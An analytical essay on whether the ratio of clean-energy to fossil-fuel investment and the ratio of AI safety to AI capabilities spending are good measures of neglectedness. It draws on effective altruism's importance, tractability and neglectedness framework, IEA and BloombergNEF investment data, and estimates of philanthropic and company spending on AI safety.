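# Clean-to-Fossil and Safety-to-Capabilities Spending Ratios as Measures of Neglectedness

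## What the two ratios are meant to measure

The clean-to-fossil ratio is the world's annual investment in clean energy divided by its annual investment in oil, gas and coal. It is about 1.8:1. The safety-to-capabilities ratio is annual spending on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, divided by annual spending on making those systems more capable, including the data centres they need. This ratio depends heavily on what one counts, but AI safety receives perhaps one dollar for every several hundred spent on building AI. Both ratios divide mitigating spending, which goes to reducing a problem, by driving spending, which goes to the activity that causes it.

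People quote figures like these as evidence that a problem is neglected, or that it no longer is. Here, neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives, and it is used as a guide to how much good an extra dollar would do. "Few" can be judged in two ways. The absolute measure is mitigating spending, the amount spent on solving the problem. The ratio measure is mitigating spending divided by driving spending, the amount spent on activities that drive the problem.

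AI safety ranks as more neglected than clean energy on both measures, since it receives far less money both in dollars and in proportion to the spending it is compared with. The measures differ in how wide they make the gap and in what would close it. If AI companies doubled their development spending while safety budgets stayed the same, AI safety would become twice as neglected on the ratio measure but no more neglected on the absolute one. Similarly, if an oil company cancels a new field, the clean-to-fossil ratio rises and climate change looks less neglected, even though spending on clean energy has not increased.

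### The three factors

The absolute measure comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework behind it at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea a mathematical form in December 2014. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours later built its own scoring system on it.

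What a donor wants to know is the good done per extra dollar. That is hard to estimate in one go for something like climate change, so in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the organisation splits it into three parts that one can estimate separately. The forum user Arepo, who went on to criticise the scheme in *Against neglectedness* (2017), set the parts out as fractions. Multiplied together, they read:

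> good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The importance of a problem is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra dollar. Multiplying these three fractions cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

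The neglectedness term is just one divided by current spending, because if the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar is a proportional increase of 1/R. Cotton-Barratt (2016) made the same point in a talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. He granted that the split is mathematically trivial, but defended it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. He also preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because he thought "neglectedness" was ambiguous, since some people use it to mean that an area ought to get more resources.

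If importance and tractability stay the same, a thousandfold increase in current spending on a problem makes an extra dollar a thousandth as valuable. In an invented example, the world spends $10 million a year on a problem. Solving 1% of it would save 1,000 years of healthy life, and a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of it. That increase would cost $100,000 and save 100 healthy years, or $1,000 per healthy year. If the world already spent $10 billion a year, a 1% increase would still save 100 healthy years but would cost $100 million, or $1 million per healthy year.

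The $10 million version could also include an industry that makes the problem worse. The ratio of mitigating to driving spending is 1:2 if the industry spends $20 million a year and 1:700 if it spends $7 billion. A healthy year costs $1,000 either way, because the formula has no term for the industry's spending. Driving spending can still matter, but only by changing importance or tractability. For instance, more investment in coal might make the problem bigger or leave behind power plants that are expensive to displace.

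80,000 Hours converts spending into a neglectedness score on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points. A problem that receives $100,000 a year or less scores 12, and one that receives $100 billion scores 0. 80,000 Hours compares factory farming, which receives under $100 million a year, with global health, which receives about $300 billion. By this measure, factory farming is over 1,000 times more neglected. Clean energy investment is in the trillions, beyond the $100 billion end of the scale.

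But much of that investment comes from companies seeking a return, which fits what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort, meaning resources that help with a problem even though the people spending them may be self-interested or focused on something else. The organisation usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness. It accounts for indirect effort under tractability, reasoning that extra direct work will achieve less where others have already tried the promising approaches. So even the absolute measure has at least two versions for climate change, one that includes spending by profit-seeking solar developers and one that excludes it. Either version works if the tractability estimate uses the same definition.

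### Why earlier spending should matter

The formula is an identity, so it cannot show on its own that crowded problems are worse places to give. If returns were constant, with each dollar solving as much of a problem as the one before, a 1% increase in a large budget would solve more than a 1% increase in a small one. Tractability would then rise in proportion to R and cancel the 1/R, so current spending helps identify where to give only if returns diminish.

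People usually assume that returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources produces the same benefit. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 forum post by the user finm, gives the algebra. If total impact is importance times tractability times the logarithm of resources spent (R), then the impact of one more unit is importance times tractability divided by R. Under this assumption, tractability stays constant as the budget grows, so 1/R fully captures how the impact of one more unit depends on the amount already spent.

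Cotton-Barratt argued for the assumption by modelling a research field as many separate problems. Their difficulties span several orders of magnitude, with roughly as many problems at each level, and the hard ones are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers take the easiest first, clearing each new level takes about ten times the resources of the previous one and yields about the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with investment. He got similar results for researchers who choose perfectly and, with some distortion, for researchers who know nothing and work on everything at once. One of his spreadsheet models applied this last case to a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 200 and 1,000 units of investment, the value of extra resources fell to about a quarter, where the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000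 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2. Cotton-Barratt himself said that the approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field.

His argument depends on the problems in a field being one-off and not too similar to one another. AI safety research seems to fit that description fairly well, but most of the money in the clean energy total pays for repeated projects, such as solar farms much like those already built. Clean energy spending may still have diminishing returns for other reasons, though this argument doesn't establish that.

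In the 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt derived the same 1/R in a different way, by asking what a dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Let z be everything spent on the problem so far, and suppose the next dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model was robust.

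When other funders are also active, his simplest version uses this year's spending instead of the total to date. He tried it on nuclear fusion with rough inputs of $5 billion a year in spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. The expected benefit came to $22 per dollar. If spending were $50 billion a year and the other inputs stayed the same, it would drop to $2.20. The guess about difficulty affects the result much less because it enters through a logarithm. He reckoned that if a solution is plausible at all, this part of tractability can hardly change the result by more than about a factor of ten. This helps explain why people debating which cause to fund so often end up arguing about spending totals.

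Both headline ratios use annual spending, so they don't reflect how much each field has spent in total. By Cotton-Barratt's formula for steady growth, a field whose budget grows 5% a year has spent 21 times its current annual budget over its history, while a field whose budget doubles every year has spent only twice its annual budget. Two fields with equal budgets today can therefore differ tenfold in how much of the easy work past spending has already funded.

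### The case for each measure

The argument for the absolute measure rests on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so the more money has already been spent on solutions, the less the next dollar can buy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is so effective that governments and large foundations already fund it, making it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to climate change. Under the framework, the amount of attention it gets worldwide is "a warning against working on" it. He said this holds only if other problems are significantly more under-resourced and the donor has not found a much better way of making progress than the typical one.

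Current spending is a proxy for the expected value of working on a problem. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) separates three uses of the word "neglectedness". One is close to a direct calculation of expected value, another is that a person cares about the cause much more than society does, and the third is that few people or dollars go into it. The last two are easier to measure, but in Oesterheld's view they matter only as proxies for the first. 80,000 Hours accepts a version of this, since it treats neglectedness as a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. A problem may attract no money because nobody can do anything about it. The philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which the EA Forum entry describes as how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional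 work. Leverage also covers cases in which returns are constant or increasing. None of these accounts includes spending that drives the problem, but if current spending matters only because it predicts the value of an additional dollar, a better predictor could in principle replace it.

The ratio measure rests on a different intuition, that the significance of mitigating spending depends on how much is spent on the opposing side. A billion dollars might change the outcome against ten billion of opposing spending, but would seem too small to matter much against a trillion. Reporting only the billion hides this difference.

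This position appears more often as a headline comparison than as a worked-out rule, and the closest positions in the effective altruism literature don't go as far. The forum user mchr3k complained that effective altruists downplay the value of work on climate change, in part by giving it low scores for neglectedness. mchr3k judged the effort by its results. Because emissions were still rising, the effort fell far short of what the problem required, however large it looked. This standard compares spending with need, whereas the ratio compares it with spending that drives the problem. The two overlap to the extent that spending that drives the problem roughly indicates how much is needed to solve it. A serious objection to any standard based on results is that a severe problem nobody can solve would always count as neglected, and donors who followed the standard would spend heavily on it and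 achieve nothing.

The talk that supplied the warning about climate change also offers better support for the ratio. Cotton-Barratt imagined miners who can extract gold with dynamite, which destroys some of it, or with a drill, which does not. If someone invents the drill first, nobody will bother with dynamite later, so how much gold they recover depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. He credited philosophers such as Nick Bostrom with the practical conclusion that people should advance technologies that make new developments safer before those that drive risk. If safety work is in a race of this kind, what matters is its pace relative to capabilities work, and a spending ratio is an obvious, if crude, way to track that. But the ratio may not track the value of an extra dollar, because a side that is far behind may have the most to gain from more money or may be too far behind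 for more money to help.

He also distinguished two questions that a word like "priority" covers: how much the world as a whole should spend on a problem, and how much good one more dollar would do given current spending. He thought a donor or small group should ask the second question, and that society as a whole should often ask the first. The absolute measure was designed for the donor's question. Many people who cite a ratio of 1:700 seem to have society's question in mind, because they are struck by how lopsided the whole allocation is. If so, some of the disagreement arises because two groups are answering different questions. This doesn't explain all of it, because people also use the ratio to tell donors where to give.

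Testing the ratio on that second use takes four steps, in order. The first is to count the money on each side, and for AI neither total is easy to count. The second is to make sure the two totals cover the same kind of spending. A year of capital expenditure on wells and power plants, which last for decades, is a poor match for a year of researchers' salaries. The third is to ask what the ratio implies about the value of an extra dollar, which may depend on whether the mitigating money replaces the harmful activity, makes it safer or fights it directly. The last is to decide how to use the ratio, because a number that misleads a donor might still be a workable target for a government.

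## Computing the clean-to-fossil ratio

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments, publishes both the clean and the fossil totals in its annual report on world energy investment. In the press release for the latest edition, *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), the IEA expects about $2.2 trillion to go to clean energy in 2026 and about $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal, which gives the ratio of 1.8:1.

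The meaning of that number depends on what the agency includes in each total. About 60% of the clean total pays for power grids, more efficient equipment and the switch from burning fuel to using electricity. The remaining 40% or so pays for producing or storing clean energy, and counting only that part gives a ratio below 1:1.

### What counts as investment

The IEA's methodology note, *Tracking energy investment* (2026), defines investment as ongoing capital spending on assets such as power plants, wells and cables. The agency spreads the cost of a power plant evenly over the years from the final decision to build it until it starts running. For an oil or gas field, it counts spending as it happens, including spending that only maintains an existing field's output.

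In the previous year's edition of *World Energy Investment* (2025), the IEA expected companies to spend just under $570 billion on finding and extracting oil and gas in 2025, with 40% of it going to slow the decline in output from existing fields. Much of the fossil total therefore goes to maintaining production rather than expanding it.

The fossil total covers fuel supply and fossil-fuel power plants. For 2026 the IEA expects just under $500 billion for oil, $330 billion for natural gas and $180 billion for coal. These add up to about $1 trillion, which leaves nearly $200 billion of the $1.2 trillion for power plants.

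The IEA's investment total excludes operating and maintenance costs, research and development, financing costs and company takeovers, which the agency studies separately. It also excludes fuel purchases, because a power company that buys coal acquires no lasting asset. Clean technologies typically cost a lot to build and little to run, so a capital-only total captures most of a wind farm's lifetime cost but a smaller share of a gas plant's, although the wells that supply the gas are counted elsewhere on the fossil side.

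When people and firms buy equipment that uses energy, the IEA counts only the extra cost of the cleaner option, because only a small part of the price of an efficient fridge, for example, goes toward saving energy. For efficiency, the extra cost is what a buyer pays above the price of equipment with average efficiency in the local market. For electrification, which means replacing fuel with electricity in things like cars and heating, it is the extra cost over a conventional baseline technology.

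Suppose an electric car costs $35,000 and a comparable petrol car costs $30,000. The IEA's method adds the $5,000 difference to clean investment. If the electric car's price falls to $30,000 or $28,000, the method adds nothing, even though the car has the same climate benefit. At $28,000 the difference is negative, but the agency leaves out cases where the cleaner choice reduces spending.

This method is also why the IEA classes all investment by energy users as clean. The agency treats an ordinary petrol car or gas boiler as the baseline, so buying one adds nothing to the total. It counts only the extra cost of equipment that saves energy or replaces fossil fuels. This makes the ratio lopsided, because purchases by energy users can raise the clean total but never the fossil one, even though people still buy equipment that burns fuel.

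Counting the full price of every car and boiler would make the total mostly a measure of spending on ordinary consumer goods. Counting only the extra cost avoids this, but someone has to estimate what buyers would otherwise have bought. The IEA says its efficiency estimate is "not definitive" and includes it so that readers can compare it with the scale of investment in supply.

### The ratio since 2015

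By the IEA's definition, spending on clean energy rose from well below spending on fossil fuels to nearly double it in about a decade. The ratios below are calculated from the agency's figures, several of which come from other outlets' reports.

| Year | Clean ($ trillion) | Fossil ($ trillion) | Clean-to-fossil ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 0.79:1 |
| 2016 to 2023 | | | above 1:1 |
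| 2024 | just over 2 | 1.20 | about 1.7:1 |
| 2025 | 2.15 | 1.15 | about 1.9:1 |
| 2026 (expected) | 2.2 | 1.2 | about 1.8:1 |

Clean energy spending overtook fossil fuel spending in 2016 and has stayed higher every year since, according to McCarthy's *Chart*, a 2025 article for the news site Canary Media that uses the IEA's data. McCarthy also notes that 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was the only year in which the world spent less than $1 trillion on fossil fuels.

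The 2015 value is the least reliable in the table. It comes from Lautec's *Clean Energy Investment is on the Rise* (2025), a company blog post that puts clean energy at 44% of all energy investment that year. The post also says that fossil fuel investment was then 30% higher than clean investment, which appears to misreport the IEA's finding. The IEA's 30% figure compares investment in fossil fuel supply with investment in the whole electricity sector, which includes coal and gas plants. However, *Five Takeaways from IEA's Report on World Energy Investment* (2025), by the energy think tank RMI, also puts the clean share at less than half ten years earlier, so a ratio below one is sound, although its exact value is unreliable.

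For 2024, Energy Now's *Global Energy Investments* (2025) gives clean investment of more than $2 trillion, and Biss's *Global clean energy investment to reach $US2.2 trillion in 2025* (2025) gives fossil investment of $1.195 trillion. Biss also reports the IEA's projection of $1.148 trillion for fossil fuels in 2025. Subtracting this from the IEA's total of $3.3 trillion leaves $2.15 trillion for clean energy.

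The IEA described clean investment as twice fossil investment in its 2025 edition and nearly twice in its 2026 edition, but rounding could account for the apparent decline. The unrounded ratio for 2025 was already below 2:1, and if the 2026 totals are correct to the nearest $0.1 trillion, the ratio for that year could be anywhere from about 1.7:1 to 2:1. The IEA also revises its estimates between editions. For example, it expected solar power to attract $450 billion in 2025, but a year later put the figure at $400 billion.

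Growth in clean spending accounts for most of the rise in the ratio since 2015. The slides from the launch of the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) put total energy investment in 2015 at $2.6 trillion. Combined with Lautec's 44%, this implies that clean investment has since grown by about $1.1 trillion while fossil investment has fallen by about $0.3 trillion. If fossil investment had stayed at its 2015 level, the ratio would now be about 1.5:1.

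The world figure also combines places and sectors with very different ratios. Biss's country totals for 2025 give ratios of about 2.4:1 in China and 2.1:1 in the United States. RMI compared clean and fossil investment in electricity alone and found 12:1 in advanced economies, 6:1 in China and 2:1 in other emerging and developing economies. Citing 12:1 without saying that it covers only electricity in advanced economies would overstate clean energy's overall lead.

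Emissions have not fallen as the ratio has changed. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a coalition of business leaders that studies how to decarbonise, reported record clean energy investment of $2.1 trillion in 2025. It found that greenhouse gas emissions had levelled off rather than fallen because energy demand was still rising. It also listed deforestation among the causes of climate change that the world has largely failed to address, and the ratio excludes spending on clearing forests.

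### Rebuilding the 2026 figure

The IEA publishes enough detail to rebuild the 2026 ratio one component at a time. The amounts below come from the press release and the full report, *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), and the sums and ratios are calculated from them. Every ratio uses $1,200 billion for fossil spending.

| What the clean side includes | Added ($ billion) | Clean total ($ billion) | Ratio |
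|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables (665), nuclear (80), storage (100), low-emissions fuels (30) | 875 | 875 | 0.73:1 |
| Plus power grids | 550 | 1,425 | 1.19:1 |
| Plus efficiency (350) and electrification (about 400) | 750 | 2,175 | 1.81:1 |

The figure for electrification is the difference between two published totals. The agency expects investment of nearly $1.6 trillion in electricity supply and infrastructure, or $2 trillion including electrification by energy users. The parts add up to $2,175 billion, which is close enough to the published $2.2 trillion that nothing large can be missing.

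The table also shows how much the ratio depends on the definition of clean energy, even when the underlying figures stay the same. Clean energy spending is about a quarter lower than fossil fuel spending under a narrow definition and about 80% higher under a broad one.

The decision on whether to count grids as clean matters most, because including them raises the clean-to-fossil ratio above 1:1. The case for including them is that solar and wind farms are of little use without cables to carry their power, and that electric cars and heat pumps need a bigger grid. Leaving grids out would also treat the two sides unequally, because the IEA's fossil total includes pipelines and other infrastructure for moving fuel.

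But a grid also carries electricity from coal and gas plants. A new line to a data centre that runs on gas power doesn't reduce emissions, yet the IEA includes it in its total for clean energy investment. Grid operators also spend money replacing old equipment, which they would have to do whatever generated the power.

It would be fairer to split the $550 billion in grid spending between the two sides than to put it all on one. The IEA says that low-emissions sources receive just over 70% of investment in power generation. A rough 70 to 30 split puts $385 billion on the clean side and $165 billion on the fossil side. This lowers the ratio for energy supply from 1.19:1 to 0.92:1, and the full ratio from 1.8:1 to about 1.5:1. Splitting grid spending by the electricity that grids carry would lower both ratios further, because fossil plants supply a larger share of today's power than they receive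 of new investment.

Spending on efficiency and electrification raises a different problem. It reduces the need for fossil fuels, so it belongs in any count of mitigating spending, but the fossil side of the ratio doesn't include equipment that uses fossil fuels. The 1.8:1 ratio therefore compares spending on producing, delivering and using clean energy with spending on only producing and delivering fossil energy.

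### BloombergNEF's narrower ratio

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, avoids this mismatch by counting only investment in energy supply on both sides of the ratio. The clean side includes renewables, nuclear power, carbon capture, hydrogen, storage and grids, but not electric vehicles or other equipment that uses energy. Trina White, an analyst at the firm, told Gearino (2026), in *Global Energy Transition Investment Grew in 2025 Despite Major Obstacles*, that the aim was a nearly like-for-like comparison.

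BloombergNEF's *Bank Financing Shows Little Progress on Climate Goals* (2025) put the ratio at 1.06:1 for 2024 and called that year the first in which clean supply attracted more investment than fossil supply. Gearino reports $1,293 billion for clean supply and $1,191 billion for fossil supply in 2025, which gives a ratio of 1.09:1. Clean supply's lead grew from $85 billion in 2024 to $102 billion in 2025, according to BloombergNEF (2026).

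This ratio is much closer to the IEA's data than the headline figures suggest. The IEA's parts gave 1.19:1 for 2026 with grids included and efficiency and electrification left out. Subtracting the $483 billion that BloombergNEF counted for grids in 2025 lowers its ratio to 0.68:1, compared with 0.73:1 from the IEA's parts without grids. The two sources cover different years and differ on some entries. For example, BloombergNEF recorded $36 billion for nuclear power in 2025, while the IEA's figure is above $80 billion. But most of the gap between 1.1:1 and 1.8:1 comes from the decision to include energy users.

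The same decision moves the year in which clean spending overtook fossil spending from 2016 on the IEA's definition to 2024 on BloombergNEF's. Even the later date is uncertain, because an earlier edition, *Third Annual Energy Supply Investment and Banking Ratios* by White, Loughead and colleagues, gave a ratio of 1.11:1 for 2023 and reported that clean supply had overtaken fossil supply that year. If 2024 was the first year above 1:1, BloombergNEF must have since lowered its 2023 figure by at least 0.11. That revision is larger than the lead it reported for 2024 or 2025, so the safest reading is that spending on the two kinds of supply is roughly equal.

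Elsewhere, BloombergNEF counted $893 billion of spending on electric vehicles and charging equipment in 2025, more than twice what the IEA's extra-cost method gives for all electrification in 2026. Adding this to clean supply would bring BloombergNEF's ratio to about 1.8:1, which matches the IEA's headline figure by coincidence.

If the ratio counts the full price of electric cars, it should also count the full price of petrol and diesel cars. Electric models made up about a quarter of new car sales in 2025, according to the IEA. As a crude estimate, if the other three-quarters cost about as much per car, they would add roughly $2.7 trillion to the fossil side and lower the ratio to about 0.6:1.

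All these totals also miss some ways of cutting fossil fuel use. Femke Nijsse, a climate policy researcher at the University of Exeter, pointed out to Gearino that BloombergNEF leaves out public transport and infrastructure for walking. She accepted that such spending is hard to estimate.

### Why banks give a lower ratio

BloombergNEF also publishes a ratio for bank financing, which is easily confused with its investment ratio. For each dollar of bank financing that went to fossil fuels in 2024, 89 cents went to low-carbon energy supply, a ratio of 0.89:1. The figure covers about 2,000 banks and counts their loans, project financing, and the shares and bonds they help energy companies sell (underwriting). Some banks now publish similar ratios for their own financing.

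The investment ratio tracks what companies and households spend on building things, while the banking ratio tracks how energy companies raise money. BloombergNEF gives two main reasons why the banking ratio is lower. Companies raise money before they spend it, so a change in the banking ratio may show up later in the investment ratio. Households also pay for many rooftop solar panels themselves, which adds to clean investment but not to the corporate financing that the banking ratio covers.

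Some gaps in the data push the banking ratio up. White and colleagues noted that energy companies had enough cash in 2023 to fund more of their projects without banks. The IEA says that large oil and gas companies often do this, so the banking figures also miss some fossil investment. White and colleagues also warned that Chinese companies had moved from bonds to loans, which banks report less fully, and that this had artificially raised the ratio. Bonds can also refinance old debt instead of funding new projects.

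The investment ratio is a better measure of how neglected climate change is than the banking ratio, because it measures spending on actual wells and wind farms. The banking ratio is more useful for finding out what a particular bank is doing. It would be a mistake to quote the banking ratio of 0.89:1 as the world's spending on clean energy relative to fossil fuels.

### What falling prices do to the ratio

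The IEA's slides show annual solar investment growing about 2.4 times, from $170 billion in 2015 to $400 billion in 2025, while the capacity added each year grew more than tenfold, from 55 to 580 gigawatts. The investment needed to add a gigawatt fell from about $3 billion to about $0.7 billion. A ratio in dollars therefore understates the growth in solar capacity added each year.

At the old price of $3 billion per gigawatt, the 580 gigawatts of solar capacity added in 2025 would have cost about $1.74 trillion instead of $400 billion. Using that figure in the IEA's 2025 total would raise the clean-to-fossil ratio from 1.9:1 to about 3:1, with no additional panels installed. The estimate is rough because oil and gas projects have also become cheaper, and nobody would have bought that much solar at the old price. But it shows that the ratio understates the physical shift toward clean energy.

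Solar is the clearest case, but falling costs also reduce measured spending on other clean technologies. The IEA says the energy investments it expects in 2026 would cost nearly twice as much without the cost reductions of the last ten years, which were largest for renewables and batteries. The extra cost of an electric car over a petrol one has fallen by around 80%, so each electric car now adds far less to the clean total than it would have in 2015. If electric cars reach the same price as petrol cars everywhere, they will add nothing to the IEA's clean total, even as they come to dominate the market.

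The IEA adjusts its figures for inflation, but it uses a general measure of prices across each country's economy, which doesn't track the price of solar panels in particular. A change in the price of clean equipment relative to fossil equipment therefore still distorts the ratio. If both became cheaper at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same.

Rising prices can also inflate the ratio. The IEA expects grid spending to rise by nearly 20% in 2026, or about $90 billion, which alone would add almost 0.08 to the ratio. The IEA attributes part of the increase to shortages that have made transformers and cables more expensive, and that part counts as clean investment even though it builds no additional grid.

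This makes year-to-year changes hard to interpret. Spending on renewable power has fallen since 2024, and the IEA gives several reasons, including cheaper solar panels and policy changes in China and the United States that have made projects riskier. Both cheaper panels and stalled projects lower the ratio, although the first is good for the climate and the second is bad. The absolute measure has the same weakness because it uses the same dollar total for clean energy. On either measure, climate change can look more neglected because solutions have become cheaper. Tracking progress therefore requires looking at capacity in gigawatts as well as spending.

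### Gas plants for data centres

Electricity demand from data centres has started to raise fossil fuel spending. Developers ordered 130 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants in 2025, the most in 25 years, and the IEA cites demand from American data centres as a major reason. The agency expects investment in gas-fired power to reach nearly $120 billion in 2026.

Some of these plants will supply data centres directly instead of feeding the public grid. Buyers have ordered about $28 billion of gas turbines for generating power on site, nearly all because of demand from technology companies. Between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, orders for on-site power at American data centres exceeded the total orders of any other country.

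Removing the whole $28 billion from the fossil side would still raise the 2026 world ratio only from 1.81:1 to 1.86:1. Even this overstates the effect on a single year, because the IEA's order figures count a project's full cost in the year of the order, while its investment totals spread the cost over the years of construction. The lag between orders and spending may also help explain why BloombergNEF recorded a $14 billion fall in spending on fossil power plants in 2025, while orders for gas plants were surging.

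The orders could matter more as construction proceeds. Strong demand in the United States and the Middle East has also left fewer turbines for other countries in the near term. Gas plants built beside American data centres may therefore partly displace plants elsewhere, in which case they would add less to total fossil investment than expected from the orders alone.

Data centres also add to the clean side. Technology companies accounted for about 40% of the corporate power purchase agreements (long-term contracts to buy electricity) signed worldwide in 2025, and they support newer technologies such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal power. The IEA estimates that building data centres brought more than $100 billion of energy investment that year. Some of it went to grid upgrades, which the agency counts as clean whatever the data centre runs on.

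A gas plant built to power AI lowers both ratios, because it adds to investment in fossil fuels and to spending on making AI systems more capable.

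## Counting what is spent on AI safety

The world spent roughly $1 billion on AI safety in 2025 and is on course to spend about $2.2 billion in 2026. No agency collects these figures as the IEA does for energy, so each total is the sum of separate estimates for philanthropic funders, AI developers, governments and universities. The 2025 total could be anywhere from $0.3 billion to $2 billion, and the 2026 total from $0.6 billion to $4.7 billion.

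| $ million | 2025 low | 2025 central | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 central | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | 220 | 410 | 550 | 470 | 1,180 | 1,800 |
| AI developers' own work | 60 | 520 | 1,220 | 60 | 940 | 2,660 |
| Governments | 40 | 100 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| Universities | under 5 | 10 | 60 | under 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 1,040 | 1,990 | 570 | 2,230 | 4,680 |

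The philanthropic row is the only one based mainly on what the spenders disclose, and its 2026 figures are partly projections. The developer row combines outside counts of safety staff, old salary figures and a guess about computing. The government and university rows are also mostly guesses, but they are small enough that errors in them hardly change the total.

Earlier estimates were far lower. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These estimates don't all count the same spending, but even the low figure for 2025 is about 35 times the 2017 estimate.

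### Philanthropic grants

Philanthropic funding for AI safety came to around $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, listed about $400 million of relevant grants, nearly three-quarters of the total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million, and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic gave about $30 million. Smaller funders gave the rest. Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish, so the true total may be higher.

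Funders will probably award about $1.8 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient and $350 million from Longview. The Longview figure is extrapolated by doubling the $177 million rise in the total on its website in the first half of the year. Another $250 million is a guess at how much the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give to AI safety. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

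*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and puts funding at $220 million in 2025, or 40% of the funders' own total. The low estimate uses this figure for 2025 and applies the same 40% share to 2026.

Adding up funders' grants counts some money twice, because funders also give to one another. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $5 million on AI safety. About 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy, so about $2 million would appear in both funders' totals. Stephen McAleese, who has published several counts of the field's money and staff, avoided this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from its total. This overlap is now minor, because the funders most likely to pass on other funders' money expect to give only about $43 million combined in 2026.

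Double counting is easier to miss when money moves between rows of the table. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The money comes from several governments, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Putting the whole programme in the government row and the company and philanthropic contributions in their own rows would count those contributions twice. Crediting each pound only to its original funder avoids this.

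Multi-year grants can be counted in full when they are awarded or year by year as they are spent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. The first method counts $11 million in 2021, and the second counts $2.2 million a year. The two methods give similar totals in a field of steady size, but awards are well above spending when budgets are growing as fast as they are in AI safety.

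The central estimate assumes that every grant lasts two years and that recipients spend it evenly. Spending in 2026 is then half of the $550 million awarded in 2025 plus half of the $1.8 billion awarded in 2026, or just under $1.2 billion. The central estimate for 2025 uses the same method and assumes that awards doubled from 2024, as Longview's did. The high estimate counts every grant in full in the year it was awarded.

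### Developers' own safety work

AI developers don't publish their safety budgets, so in 2023 McAleese estimated them by multiplying the number of safety staff at each company by their median salary. He then doubled the result to cover other costs such as payroll taxes, office space and computing. He chose the factor of two after looking at the tax returns of two safety non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

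For OpenAI, McAleese assumed 5 to 20 safety staff with a median salary of $290,000, and roughly doubled that to get a cost of about $600,000 each. He used the same cost per person for Anthropic, although doubling his salary figure for that company would have given $720,000. Adding Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, brought the total to $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

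Newer staff counts are higher but differ from one another. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese listed 85 technical safety researchers and 20 governance staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the final numbers intuitive guesses. Several readers thought they were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30. Another noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upward, and suggested the latest ones might be 50% to 100% too low.

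A count from March 2026 found over three times as many. The columnist Parmy Olson reports in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint) that the research firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. She had asked for the search after the companies declined to give her numbers. Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 people, said that safety was part of all its key teams.

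At McAleese's $600,000 per person, the 105 people he counted would cost $63 million a year, and the 373 Glass.ai counted would cost $224 million. That pay figure is from 2023 and is probably too low now. Each extra $100,000 of median salary would add about $75 million to the larger total. Staff numbers are also changing quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus. Each additional 1% of those employees working on safety would add about $32 million.

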